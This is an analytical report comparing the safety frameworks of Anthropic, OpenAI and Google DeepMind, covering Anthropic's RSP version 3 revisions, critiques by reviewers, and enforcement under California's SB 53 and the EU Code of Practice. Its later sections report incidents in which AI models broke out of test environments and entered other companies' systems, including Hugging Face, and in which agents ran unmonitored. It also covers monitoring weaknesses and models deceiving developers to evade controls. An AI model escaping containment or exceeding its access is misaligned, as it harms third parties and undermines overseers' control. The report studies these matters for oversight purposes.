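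These changes removed promises about what Anthropic would do next. They did not weaken any safeguard already in operation, and Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections.

### What it added, and which parts are duties

| Addition in version 3.0 | Status | What Anthropic undertook |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Reports | Duty | Publish one every three to six months, with an overall assessment of risk and the reasons for going ahead |
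| Risky models used only inside the company | Duty | Publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that such a model poses significant extra risk |
| Access for employees | Duty | Share unredacted Risk Reports with regular-clearance staff |
| Frontier Safety Roadmap | Duty to publish, but the goals are aims | Set goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy, and report whether it meets them |
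| External review | Duty in one case, otherwise an aim | Obtain a review if a report covers models past the automated research threshold and has significant redactions |
| Recommendations to the industry | Aim | "Strive to advance" them |

It is easy to check whether Anthropic has met its duty to publish Risk Reports. It published the first alongside the new policy on 24 February and the second on 14 August, ten days before the six-month deadline.

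The Roadmap is harder to classify because the policy words some of its goals like duties. For models that cross the automated research threshold, the policy states that Anthropic "will" keep central logs of all its critical AI development, run ambitious security projects, and get better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty programs combined. A footnote explains that this list only summarizes other parts of the policy and related documents. Several of the items are Roadmap goals, which Anthropic may change.

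Anthropic will "strive to avoid" lowering a goal merely because it can't meet it. This addresses the right problem, since companies are most tempted to rewrite a target when they are about to miss it. But an outsider would have trouble proving that Anthropic had lowered a goal for that reason, because the company could almost always give a different reason, such as a better understanding of the risk.

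Anthropic must get external review only if a model has crossed the threshold and the redactions are significant, and it largely controls both conditions. Anthropic itself decides whether the model has crossed the threshold, while the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust decides whether the redactions are significant. When it published version 3.0, Anthropic wrote that its models did not yet require external review but that it was already running pilots.

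### The revisions up to version 3.4

Anthropic revised the new policy four times by 8 July. Some revisions made outside review more likely by strengthening the trust's role, but others gave the company more discretion.

Version 3.0 required "separate internal reviewers" to look for weaknesses in each Risk Report. Under the current text, Anthropic only has to solicit "comprehensive internal feedback", so the reviewers no longer have to be separate from the people who wrote the report. Anthropic changed how it uses internal feedback in version 3.1, and its log describes that version's changes as mostly clarifications.

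In version 3.3, Anthropic rewrote the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Previously, a model crossed the threshold if it could "significantly help" a team make weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. Now a model crosses it if a team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates could use the model to do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of a few hundred leading specialists. The weapons need only be about as destructive as COVID-19. The new threshold therefore requires more help from the model but less destructive weapons, so a model could reach either version first. The new version is more specific, since it gives biologists a defined team and kind of expert to argue about.

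Version 3.3 also changed when Anthropic must publish an analysis between Risk Reports. Version 3.0 required one when a model used only inside the company posed significant risks beyond those of its public models. Now the risks must significantly exceed those of every model Anthropic has already analyzed publicly, and they must concern misalignment or automated research. An internal model that was dangerous only because of its knowledge of biology would no longer require a separate analysis.

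Version 3.4 narrowed the automated research threshold. Suppose that AI progress would slow by half next year without AI tools, because researchers have already made the easy improvements, but that the tools double it back to this year's pace. Half of that progress would depend on AI, but Anthropic specified that this would not meet the threshold. It reasoned that the trend might simply continue, whereas the threshold is meant to catch the start of a runaway acceleration. The distinction is sensible, but the threshold also determines when the duties on external review and some of the duties on delay begin, so narrowing it postpones them too.

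The same revision required that at least 200 employees see the unredacted reports, instead of all regular-clearance staff. Anthropic cited its growth and the sensitivity of some information as reasons for the change. It also committed to disclosing each redaction in the public version.

### The case for giving up the promise

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023. He and Anthropic argued that the promise no longer suited the conditions the company faced.

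Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would produce evidence strong enough to persuade governments and rivals to act. Instead, it found what it calls a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

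Anthropic also said that the American political climate favored competitiveness over safety rules, and that one company might be unable to build the safeguards needed at the higher levels. It quoted RAND's view that the fifth and highest level on RAND's security scale is "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they were easy to meet, but thought this would go against the policy's intent.

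The RAND example makes the problem look more immediate than it was. According to GovAI, the security standard that Anthropic had called ASL-4 corresponded to RAND's fourth level, not its fifth. Meeting the fourth level, which is meant to stop state-level attackers, would be expensive, but the example doesn't show that Anthropic's next obligation was impossible.

The argument about ambiguity is better, though it explains only part of the change. It shows why Anthropic couldn't persuade others with its test results. But Anthropic had acted on its own doubts with ASL-3, at what it called "reasonable costs", and the argument doesn't show that it should stop doing so. At the next level, however, acting on those doubts might have meant pausing for a long time because of evidence that convinced almost nobody else.

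Another argument is that the promise could bias Anthropic's own judgment. As GovAI summarized it, a company that must pay for expensive safeguards or pause once it declares a threshold crossed has a reason not to declare it. If that is right, the people who judged Opus 4.6 to be below the entry-level researcher threshold had a reason to want that answer. Version 3 reduces this pressure by making the consequences of admitting danger milder, but some pressure remains because crossing the automated research threshold can still lead to an external review or a delay.

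Karnofsky objected to binding commitments more generally. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, summarized his argument that a company can't foresee which promises will turn out to be good and may later be bound to the wrong action. Anthropic's history offers some support for this, since it had promised tests every three months and later concluded that this made the tests worse.

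### GovAI's mixed verdict

GovAI's researchers first reacted badly to the new policy but became more positive as they studied it. They thought dropping the pause commitment made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They also worried that other companies, many of which had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without becoming more transparent in return.

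They still thought dropping the promise openly was better than the two alternatives they considered. If Anthropic kept the promise and honored it, it might have to pause and fall behind. If it instead used the exception for careless rivals, it would have a reason to understate how much risk its own models added.

But Anthropic had other choices. GovAI itself proposed that the company commit to minimum staffing or spending on its safety goals, or require the board's approval before releasing models above a certain level of ability. Anthropic could also have promised a fixed pause of, say, 60 days, during which the board would examine the evidence. This would have been far less of a burden than an open-ended pause and would still have interrupted a release.

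GovAI thought the Risk Reports and the Roadmap partly made up for the loss, especially because the reports cover models that Anthropic uses only internally. Its main reservation was that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact. GovAI also thought that if the real problem was a lack of coordination, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for regulation.

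### The complaint that Anthropic broke its word

Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the AI industry closely, called the change a matter of trust in the title of his post, but he agreed with part of Anthropic's case. He thanked Anthropic for abandoning the promise openly and early, which he thought was better than breaking it silently later. He quoted Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, as calling the old policy "obviously unworkable". Neither thought that Anthropic should pause merely because it had once said it would.

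They objected that people had relied on the promise. A critic had earlier complained online that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read it. Habryka reported that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company as Odysseus was bound to the mast, so that he couldn't steer toward the Sirens. Some people had based their decision about whether to support Anthropic partly on such assurances.

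After the change, Hubinger maintained that he had meant only that the policy drew clear lines, not that the lines would never move. This is a valid distinction between how specific a policy is and how binding it is. But he was originally replying to someone who wanted to know whether Anthropic would really stop, and a reader could easily have taken clear conditions as an assurance that it would.

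Mowshowitz also thought the change went further than Anthropic's argument about rivals required. The old exception applied only if a rival was careless, whereas version 3 allows Anthropic to be the first to pass a threshold. Anthropic's promise to delay if it has a clear lead limits this somewhat, but it covers only models past the automated research threshold.

In a second *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* post, Mowshowitz wrote that he would normally have examined the exact wording more closely, but saw less reason to because Anthropic had designed the new policy around flexibility.

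### Whether an amendable promise can bind

One reply to this criticism is that Anthropic removed nothing binding, because it had always reserved the right to amend the policy. The board could indeed change the text after consulting the trust, and the footnote about competitors already made the promise conditional. METR's original account of such policies, in 2023, had recommended an exception for companies whose rivals rushed ahead.

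The promise to pause mattered even though Anthropic had the right to amend it. While it stood, if the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic could wait, break its word, or change the rule in public. Each option had a downside, which gave the company a reason to finish the safeguards in time. Under version 3, in many cases it can also go ahead and explain itself in a Risk Report. GovAI doubted that a report admitting an unacceptable risk would provoke the same reaction as a broken promise to pause.

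Anthropic's account of the old policy also contradicts the reply. Anthropic says the policy pushed it to develop the classifiers that now block dangerous questions about biology, and that it wanted staff to treat such safeguards as requirements for launching a model. A rule that bound nobody could not have had this effect. If the rule did have it, removing the alternative of not launching took away part of what made the rule work.

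It is harder to judge how much Anthropic gave up. GovAI was less troubled than other critics because it had never thought a pause was likely. The new policy keeps part of METR's 2023 exception, which required a company to admit openly that it was going ahead with dangerous models. Anthropic must now acknowledge when it thinks its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous. The objection that Anthropic could amend the old promise applies equally to the new duties, which the board can amend by the same procedure.

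Later events showed that a company can slow down without having promised to. After several incidents in 2026 in which models misbehaved, Cotra noted in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that both Anthropic and OpenAI had reported slowing their reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, to improve safety. Mowshowitz had promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at real cost. Anthropic's postponement of its next training run might meet that condition if it lasts long enough.

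These decisions support Karnofsky's view that judgment can sometimes achieve what a rule would. But since no rule required the delay, Anthropic can end it at any time, and outsiders have no agreed condition for judging whether it did so too early.

The argument was still going on in October, when Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, included version 3 in a list of nine reasons to doubt Anthropic because that version abandoned commitments to slow down or stop. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility and listed other decisions that had cost Anthropic money, including a delay to its Mythos model.

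### What the Risk Reports have revealed so far

Anthropic offered its Risk Reports as partial compensation for the old promise, and METR has now reviewed parts of both.

METR (2026) first reviewed the February report's argument that models up to Opus 4.6 carried a very low risk of catastrophe from automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its employees used the model. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. It also thought the argument failed to account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it. METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model, but would probably have disagreed on the report's evidence alone.

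The August report ran to 186 pages. In its largest early section, Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that section for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

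METR agreed with Anthropic mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. Anthropic had made a broader case, which included claims that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely and that its safeguards would probably prevent harm from several other kinds of misalignment. Further progress will remove the models' limitations, so if the next model is much more capable, METR's main reason for agreeing may no longer apply, and Anthropic would have to rely on the parts of its case that METR found weaker.

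The reviewers had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of the Risk Report, which led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is a good argument for external review and a reason for caution about the parts of a Risk Report that no outsider has checked.

The terms of this review were looser than the policy's terms for a mandatory review. Jurkovic and colleagues described their work as "relatively lightweight" and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have redacted their review or vetoed its publication but did neither, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. In a mandatory review, outsiders must protect confidential information but may otherwise publish their criticism.

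For its next assessment, METR had much more access and a right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. METR's opinion has no automatic effect, because the policy's duties for highly capable models begin only when Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed the policy's automated research threshold.

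Greater access didn't let the public see more of the evidence. METR wrote in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic explained that the information could help other developers go faster. This may well be true, and if so, it would be a safety reason for secrecy. Readers now have to trust METR's judgment instead of Anthropic's, which is an improvement, but they still can't check most of that evidence themselves.

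The reports have also revealed failures that outsiders might never have discovered. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers against chemical and biological weapons and raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, so if the gap was in those, it must have begun under version 2.2 and continued into version 3. Neither the old promise to pause nor the first Risk Report had revealed it. A heading in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* commentary also mentions an incident in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions.

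Disclosing such things gives a company's critics material, and neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind has committed to such regular overall assessments in its framework. Chris Painter, METR's president, told a US Senate subcommittee in September that policymakers needed "reliable, factual information" about what AI systems had done (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). The testimony was about incidents with AI agents, but Risk Reports can supply some of the same information. Cotra wrote that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, which suggests that even a candid report can't establish that it won't.

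### The rules now in force

| | Anthropic (3.4) | OpenAI (2) | Google DeepMind (3.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must it stop training? | Only in two situations that depend on its rivals | Yes, at Critical, until it has specified safeguards | Only by implication, if it can't make the risk acceptable |
| Must it hold back a release? | In the same two situations | Yes, from High upward, until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Yes, until a governance body approves the safety case |
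| Must it publish regular risk assessments? | Yes, every three to six months | No | No |

Suppose each company finds next year that a new model can do the work of its entire research staff, and that the company needs six more months to build security that could keep out a foreign intelligence service.

Anthropic would have to delay only if it clearly had the lead, or if its competitors were all demonstrably careful and its own protections were worse than theirs. Otherwise it could continue, though it would "strongly consider" a pause and would have to describe the risk publicly and, if it redacted much of its report, obtain an external review. OpenAI would probably rate the model Critical and would have to halt development until it had specified the necessary safeguards, unless its leadership accepted the remaining risk. Google DeepMind would need an approved safety case before releasing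 the model or using it internally on a large scale, but its framework has no specific step for stopping training.

OpenAI therefore now has the firmest halting rule of the three on paper, although it hasn't changed the wording since April 2025. The rule came close to a real test with Astra, which OpenAI released as a Critical model after slowing part of its training. The rule describes a halt, which is more than a slowdown, but it allows work to resume once OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI decides when it has done so.

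Anthropic's firmest remaining commitment is to maintain its protections against basic chemical and biological weapons, and this too has no clear consequence for failure. GovAI noted that the policy no longer makes clear whether Anthropic would pause if it couldn't meet such a commitment. Version 2.2 had listed the steps Anthropic would take in that case, at least for ASL-3, ending with deleting the model.

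## California and EU law: when a company's own words can be enforced

Until the end of 2025, a company that broke its own framework mainly risked bad publicity and losing staff. On 1 January 2026, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect, and the state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million each time a large AI company violates its framework. In the EU, the European Commission gained the power on 2 August 2026 to fine providers of the most capable models. Exact promises could therefore bind a company more than before, but only if they appear in a document that the law covers.

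### What Senate Bill 53 requires

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 in September 2025, after vetoing a broader bill the year before. An analysis for the California State Assembly called SB 53 a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the think tank CSIS, found the same pattern in other states, where ambitious bills failed and modest ones that mirrored industry practice passed. According to GovAI, the companies' frameworks also served as a foundation for New York's RAISE Act.

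The main duties in the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had over $500 million in revenue the previous year. These companies must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessments, security for unreleased weights, and risks from models the company uses only internally.

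Like METR's list of common elements, the law addresses whether a company has covered a subject, not how strict the company's rule is. It doesn't set any thresholds or require any particular safeguard.

A company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model, send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how it manages that risk, or whether it follows its framework. The ban doesn't cover statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time.

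SB 53 sets a much lower threshold for a catastrophe than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does. Under the law, a single incident counts if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage.

Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, which depends on how severe the violation was. The law doesn't specify how to count violations, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* noted that what counts as one "remains legally unclear". Suppose a company releases a model without three safeguards it promised and leaves it available for 30 days. That might be one violation, three (one per safeguard) or 90 (one per safeguard per day), so the maximum penalty could be from $1 million to $90 million.

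The Attorney General also has to find out about a violation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that outsiders had done little to assess whether companies follow their frameworks, partly because there are no standardized audits. SB 53 protects employees who report violations, but its main protections cover only those whose job involves managing the risk of critical safety incidents.

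### Whether the law rewards vague promises

A vague promise can leave a company in much less legal danger than a precise one, even if the company is far less careful. If a company promises to test its models every 90 days and finishes a round of tests on day 93, the Attorney General needs only two dates to prove a violation. If another company promises to test "regularly" and waits 300 days, the Attorney General would have to persuade a court that once in 300 days isn't regular.

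A cautious lawyer would therefore advise the first company to replace "every 90 days" with "regularly". The change would be legal because SB 53 sets no minimum testing frequency.

The fines alone are probably too small to determine this choice. If a company made ten exact promises and had a 5% chance of missing each one in a given year, it would commit one violation every two years on average. At the maximum penalty, that would cost $500,000 a year, or 0.1% of revenue for the smallest company the law covers. The fine for a test that was three days late, like Anthropic's in 2024, would presumably be much lower than the maximum. A company might worry more about a public finding that it had broken the law than about the fine.

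Vague wording also protects a company less in court than in a public argument. Courts often decide whether someone took "reasonable" care, and an Attorney General who sues can demand internal records. A company could lose if it had promised to reduce a risk to an "acceptable level" and its own experts had written that the risk was unacceptable, though few cases would be that clear.

SB 53 can't be the only reason the companies removed figures from their frameworks, because they began doing so before it became law. OpenAI dropped its testing interval in April 2025, and Google DeepMind dropped its "2x" threshold a week before Newsom signed the bill, though both may have expected regulation.

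Anthropic and OpenAI limited their legal exposure in another way, by keeping their well-known frameworks as voluntary policies and each writing a separate document to comply with the law.

### Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework

Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 in September 2025 and cited its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) as the kind of practice the bill would hold companies accountable for. In December, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework and said that this document would be its framework for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", while the RSP would remain its "voluntary safety policy".

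| | Responsible Scaling Policy (3.4) | Frontier Compliance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Voluntary policy on the risks Anthropic considers most important | Compliance with SB 53 and other rules |
| Risks covered | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; sabotage and loss of control; harmful manipulation |
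| Earlier versions | Public, most revisions with marked-up copies | Three withdrawn, with a changelog that describes them |
| Penalty under SB 53 for breaking it | None, if the law covers only the compliance framework | Up to $1 million per violation |

The compliance framework covers more risks than the RSP. In February 2026, Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear weapons and cyber operations from the RSP, but in July it still listed all of them among the risks it assesses under the compliance framework. Someone who read only the RSP would wrongly conclude that the company had no written approach to cyberattacks.

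Anthropic's record-keeping is much worse for the compliance framework than for the RSP. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how companies change their frameworks, found a changelog describing four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. Anthropic had removed the three earlier versions from the site that hosted them, so readers can't check the changelog against the texts. SB 53 requires a company to publish its current framework but has no rule about keeping old versions online.

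Zhu also found that Anthropic had moved its commitments on security audits from the RSP to the compliance framework without mentioning this in its explanation of version 3.0. Someone comparing versions of the RSP would see only that the commitments had disappeared. But if they were moved unchanged, they became more binding, because the Attorney General can now enforce them.

### Whether breaking the RSP could be illegal

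SB 53 penalizes a company that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". If that means only the document a company has designated as its framework under the law, Anthropic could break the RSP without violating this part of the law.

The Attorney General could argue that the RSP is also a framework under SB 53. The law defines a framework by its content, as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and the RSP fits that description. Anthropic could answer that the law requires "a" framework, which it has published, and that penalizing companies for additional voluntary policies would discourage them from having any. The law's text doesn't settle the question, but Anthropic seems to have the better argument.

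The law is more likely to apply to the RSP through the ban on misleading statements, which covers anything a company says about how it manages catastrophic risk. If Anthropic wrote in a Risk Report that it had followed the RSP when it knew it had not, that statement could be illegal even if breaking the RSP was not. The RSP's detail does create some legal risk here, because a claim about a specific safeguard is easier to prove false than a claim about being careful.

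In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers. If the gap was in the ASL-3 classifiers, it lasted until at least late April 2026, nearly four months after SB 53 took effect. Whether it violated the law would depend on what Anthropic had promised about those classifiers in its compliance framework at the time, and the public can no longer check the versions Anthropic has withdrawn. If Anthropic said during the gap that the classifiers were fully working, the statement was wrong, but the good-faith exception would probably protect the company as long as it had no reason to know about the gap.

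In its December 2025 announcement, Anthropic wrote that SB 53 ensured "these commitments can't be abandoned quietly" as models became more capable or competition grew. Two months later, it openly abandoned its promise to pause, but it probably had no legal duty to justify the change because it had already declared the RSP voluntary.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, made an early public allegation under SB 53. It accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the Preparedness Framework required (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

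OpenAI had treated the model as High in cybersecurity, which it had not done for any earlier release. According to the Midas Project, this rating required safeguards against misalignment, in case the model deceived its developers, sabotaged safety research or hid its abilities. The group said OpenAI didn't appear to have put these in place.

OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. In its safety report on the model, the company had said it needed these safeguards only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It didn't think GPT-5.3-Codex had that ability. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" but said it was confident it had complied with SB 53.

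The Midas Project reads the rule as requiring safeguards for any model rated High, so OpenAI would have broken it if the safeguards were missing. OpenAI reads the rule as requiring them only if the model could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure this ability. It relied instead on indirect tests and the opinions of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model already led the world on tests of autonomous work.

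OpenAI also treated its doubts about the model's cybersecurity and autonomy differently. It lacked "definitive evidence" that the model was High in cybersecurity, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, but applied the High safeguards anyway. It also lacked a definitive test for autonomy, but concluded that the model was below the threshold. If it had been as cautious about autonomy as about cybersecurity, it would have needed the extra safeguards even under its own reading of the rule.

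Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him and criticized OpenAI for not updating its plan before the release. Under SB 53, OpenAI could have added the condition about autonomy to its framework, published a justification within 30 days, and released the model with the same safeguards. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law lets companies choose their own plan and change it as needed.

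The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation, so its silence doesn't show whether it took up the complaint.

The complaint supports the view that exact wording creates legal risk, because the Midas Project could identify a trigger and a safeguard that seemed to be missing. But the rule wasn't exact enough to settle the dispute. There would have been much less to argue about if OpenAI had stated clearly whether a High rating alone was enough to require the safeguard.

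### OpenAI's separate legal document

Less than four months later, on 28 May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it described as its framework under California's law and a public summary of its EU framework. The Preparedness Framework would continue to cover OpenAI's own approach, including practices that OpenAI said "go beyond current legal requirements".

The new document sorts models into three risk tiers each for cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and loss of control. For biological weapons, the second and third tiers closely follow the definitions of High and Critical in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI calls most of the loss-of-control tiers "exploratory" and hasn't defined any tiers for harmful manipulation.

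The governance framework's definitions are about as detailed as the Preparedness Framework's, but the consequences are much vaguer. It has no halting rule for its third tier like the Preparedness Framework's rule for Critical models. OpenAI commits only to "appropriate" safeguards and to not deploying a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels. The governance framework also has no rule tying a cyber rating to safeguards against misalignment, the kind of rule at issue in February. A similar complaint would now be harder to bring, though OpenAI may have left these rules out for other reasons.

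In July 2026, after an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face's systems, Calvin and Johnston told Fortune (2026) that the model seemed to meet the Preparedness Framework's definition of Critical in cybersecurity. Calvin asked whether OpenAI planned to have safeguards that met the Critical standard before going further. Under the Preparedness Framework, a Critical rating would have required OpenAI to stop. But under the governance framework, a third-tier rating doesn't automatically require anything, and the document covers internal models only "in some cases". The document OpenAI chose for complying with the law therefore leaves out its halting rule, which is the firmest of the three companies'.

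The Attorney General could try to connect the two documents. OpenAI wrote that together they "describe OpenAI's practices", and it referred readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of how it decides on deployments. But OpenAI described the Preparedness Framework as going beyond the law, which suggests that it didn't mean every rule in the framework to be enforceable.

The governance framework still contains some promises that are easy to check. OpenAI must review the framework at least once every 12 months, publish a changelog within 30 days of any material update, and decide every six months whether to update its reports on its most capable models. The framework also has no competitor clause. If OpenAI weakened its safeguards under the competitor clause in the Preparedness Framework, it would still have to keep the remaining risk acceptable under the governance framework.

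Google DeepMind's legal exposure depends on which document Google uses for SB 53. If it is the Frontier Safety Framework, the Attorney General could demand records showing whether a governance body had approved a safety case before a release. Proving that the body was wrong to find the risk "acceptable" would be much harder. If Google uses a separate document, as its two rivals do, it must comply with that one instead.

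### Rewriting a promise instead of breaking it

Under SB 53, a company that is about to break a promise can still change it first. The company has 30 days after a material change to publish the new text and a justification. The law doesn't require it to announce the change in advance or list what has changed.

To measure how much readers can learn from companies' explanations of their revisions, Zhu compared successive versions of several companies' frameworks and looked for each change in the company's own account. Eight revisions had a published account that he could assess this way. For 64% of the material changes in those revisions, the account either didn't mention the change or named only its general subject. If naming the general subject counts as disclosing the change, the undisclosed share falls to 30%.

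| Revision | Material changes | Not clearly identified | Not mentioned at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, first version to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% |

Companies also failed to clearly identify, in their accounts, 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one. Zhu didn't conclude that anyone was hiding changes deliberately, since the people who write these accounts may be more interested in what they have added.

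Only Anthropic publishes marked-up copies that show every change. But it didn't publish one for version 3.0, its largest revision, and its explanation of that version was no more complete than OpenAI's of its 2025 rewrite.

The stricter figures are less reliable than the lenient ones. Zhu designed the coding rules himself, and Anthropic's Claude models did the first round of coding and the later checks. The models' coding often differed from his on whether a company had announced a change fully or only in part, but mostly matched his on which changes the company hadn't mentioned at all.

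Companies failed to clearly identify 60% of their changes before SB 53 took effect and 67% afterwards. The sample is only three revisions before and five after, so it doesn't show that the law made things worse, but there is no sign yet that it has helped. A company can meet its duty to justify a change by making a general statement, such as that its safeguards are now less prescriptive. Zhu proposed requiring companies to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens a commitment.

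### The EU Code of Practice

California mostly requires companies to follow rules they write themselves. The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Companies can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice. A Commission spokesman confirmed in April that Anthropic had committed to the code (Landauro, 2026, *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says*). OpenAI and Google have also signed, but Meta declined.

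The Code's safety and security chapter requires a company to define measurable risk tiers, based mainly on what a model can do, and to explain how it uses them to decide whether a risk is acceptable. The company may go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must take further measures, such as adding safeguards or withdrawing the model.

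By signing the Code, Anthropic accepted a condition in the EU similar to the promise it removed from the RSP in February 2026. The company still decides what is acceptable, so the condition isn't as strict as it sounds. But the Commission can challenge that decision, which nobody outside Anthropic could do under the RSP.

The tiers may be less measurable than they are meant to be under the Code. OpenAI's third tier for cyberattacks, for example, includes models that can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. Before experts could test for this, they would have to agree on how many systems count as "many" and how well protected a "hardened" system must be.

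Signatories to the Code must send each update of their framework to the Commission's AI Office within five business days, but they are allowed to publish just a summary. A company could therefore make exact promises that regulators can check but the public never sees, so comparing published documents may mislead readers about which company has committed to more.

| | California | EU |
|---|---|---|
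| What a company must do | Follow the framework it has published | Assess and reduce systemic risks |
| Minimum content of the framework | Ten subjects | Measurable tiers and a rule for accepting risks, for signatories of the Code |
| Who enforces the law | Attorney General | European Commission |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | 3% of yearly sales |

For a company with $10 billion in yearly sales, the largest EU fine would be about $300 million, 300 times the largest single penalty in California. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to evaluate models itself and restrict their access to the EU market, The Next Web reported that month.

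### The investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission's new powers may soon be tested. Both companies disclosed in summer 2026 that models had broken out of test environments during trials of their hacking ability and entered other organizations' systems without permission, according to Yicai's *两家美国人工智能公司面临欧盟正式调查* (2026). The AI Office asked both companies for more information. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described this as the first enforcement test of the EU's rules.

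By 6 December, the Commission was assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies and could open formal investigations that month, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The incidents affected Hugging Face and three other companies.

Unlike the Midas Project's complaint, these inquiries don't seem to depend on the exact wording of a promise. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Office asked how the companies test and contain their models. Neither vague wording nor the detail of the RSP, which has no threshold for cyberattacks, would help much in answering that.

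Constantin also reported that some lawyers doubt that the AI Act applies, because it exempts research and the models escaped during tests. The Commission seems to take a broad view of its powers. In April, its spokesman told reporters that the Code's duties cover risks from services that a company "may or may not" offer in Europe. But that statement was about services and may not apply to a model still in testing.

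California's incident-reporting rules may not cover these escapes. Under SB 53, a critical safety incident generally involves death, injury or catastrophic harm. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls. The deception must materially increase catastrophic risk and happen outside a test designed to provoke it. Cases where models broke into other companies' systems without hurting anyone would count only if they fit that exception.

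### Whether consumer-protection law could apply

SB 53 leaves other legal remedies in place. American consumer-protection law bans deceptive business practices, and the Federal Trade Commission has used it against companies that broke promises in their privacy policies. A regulator could try the same approach with a broken promise about AI safety.

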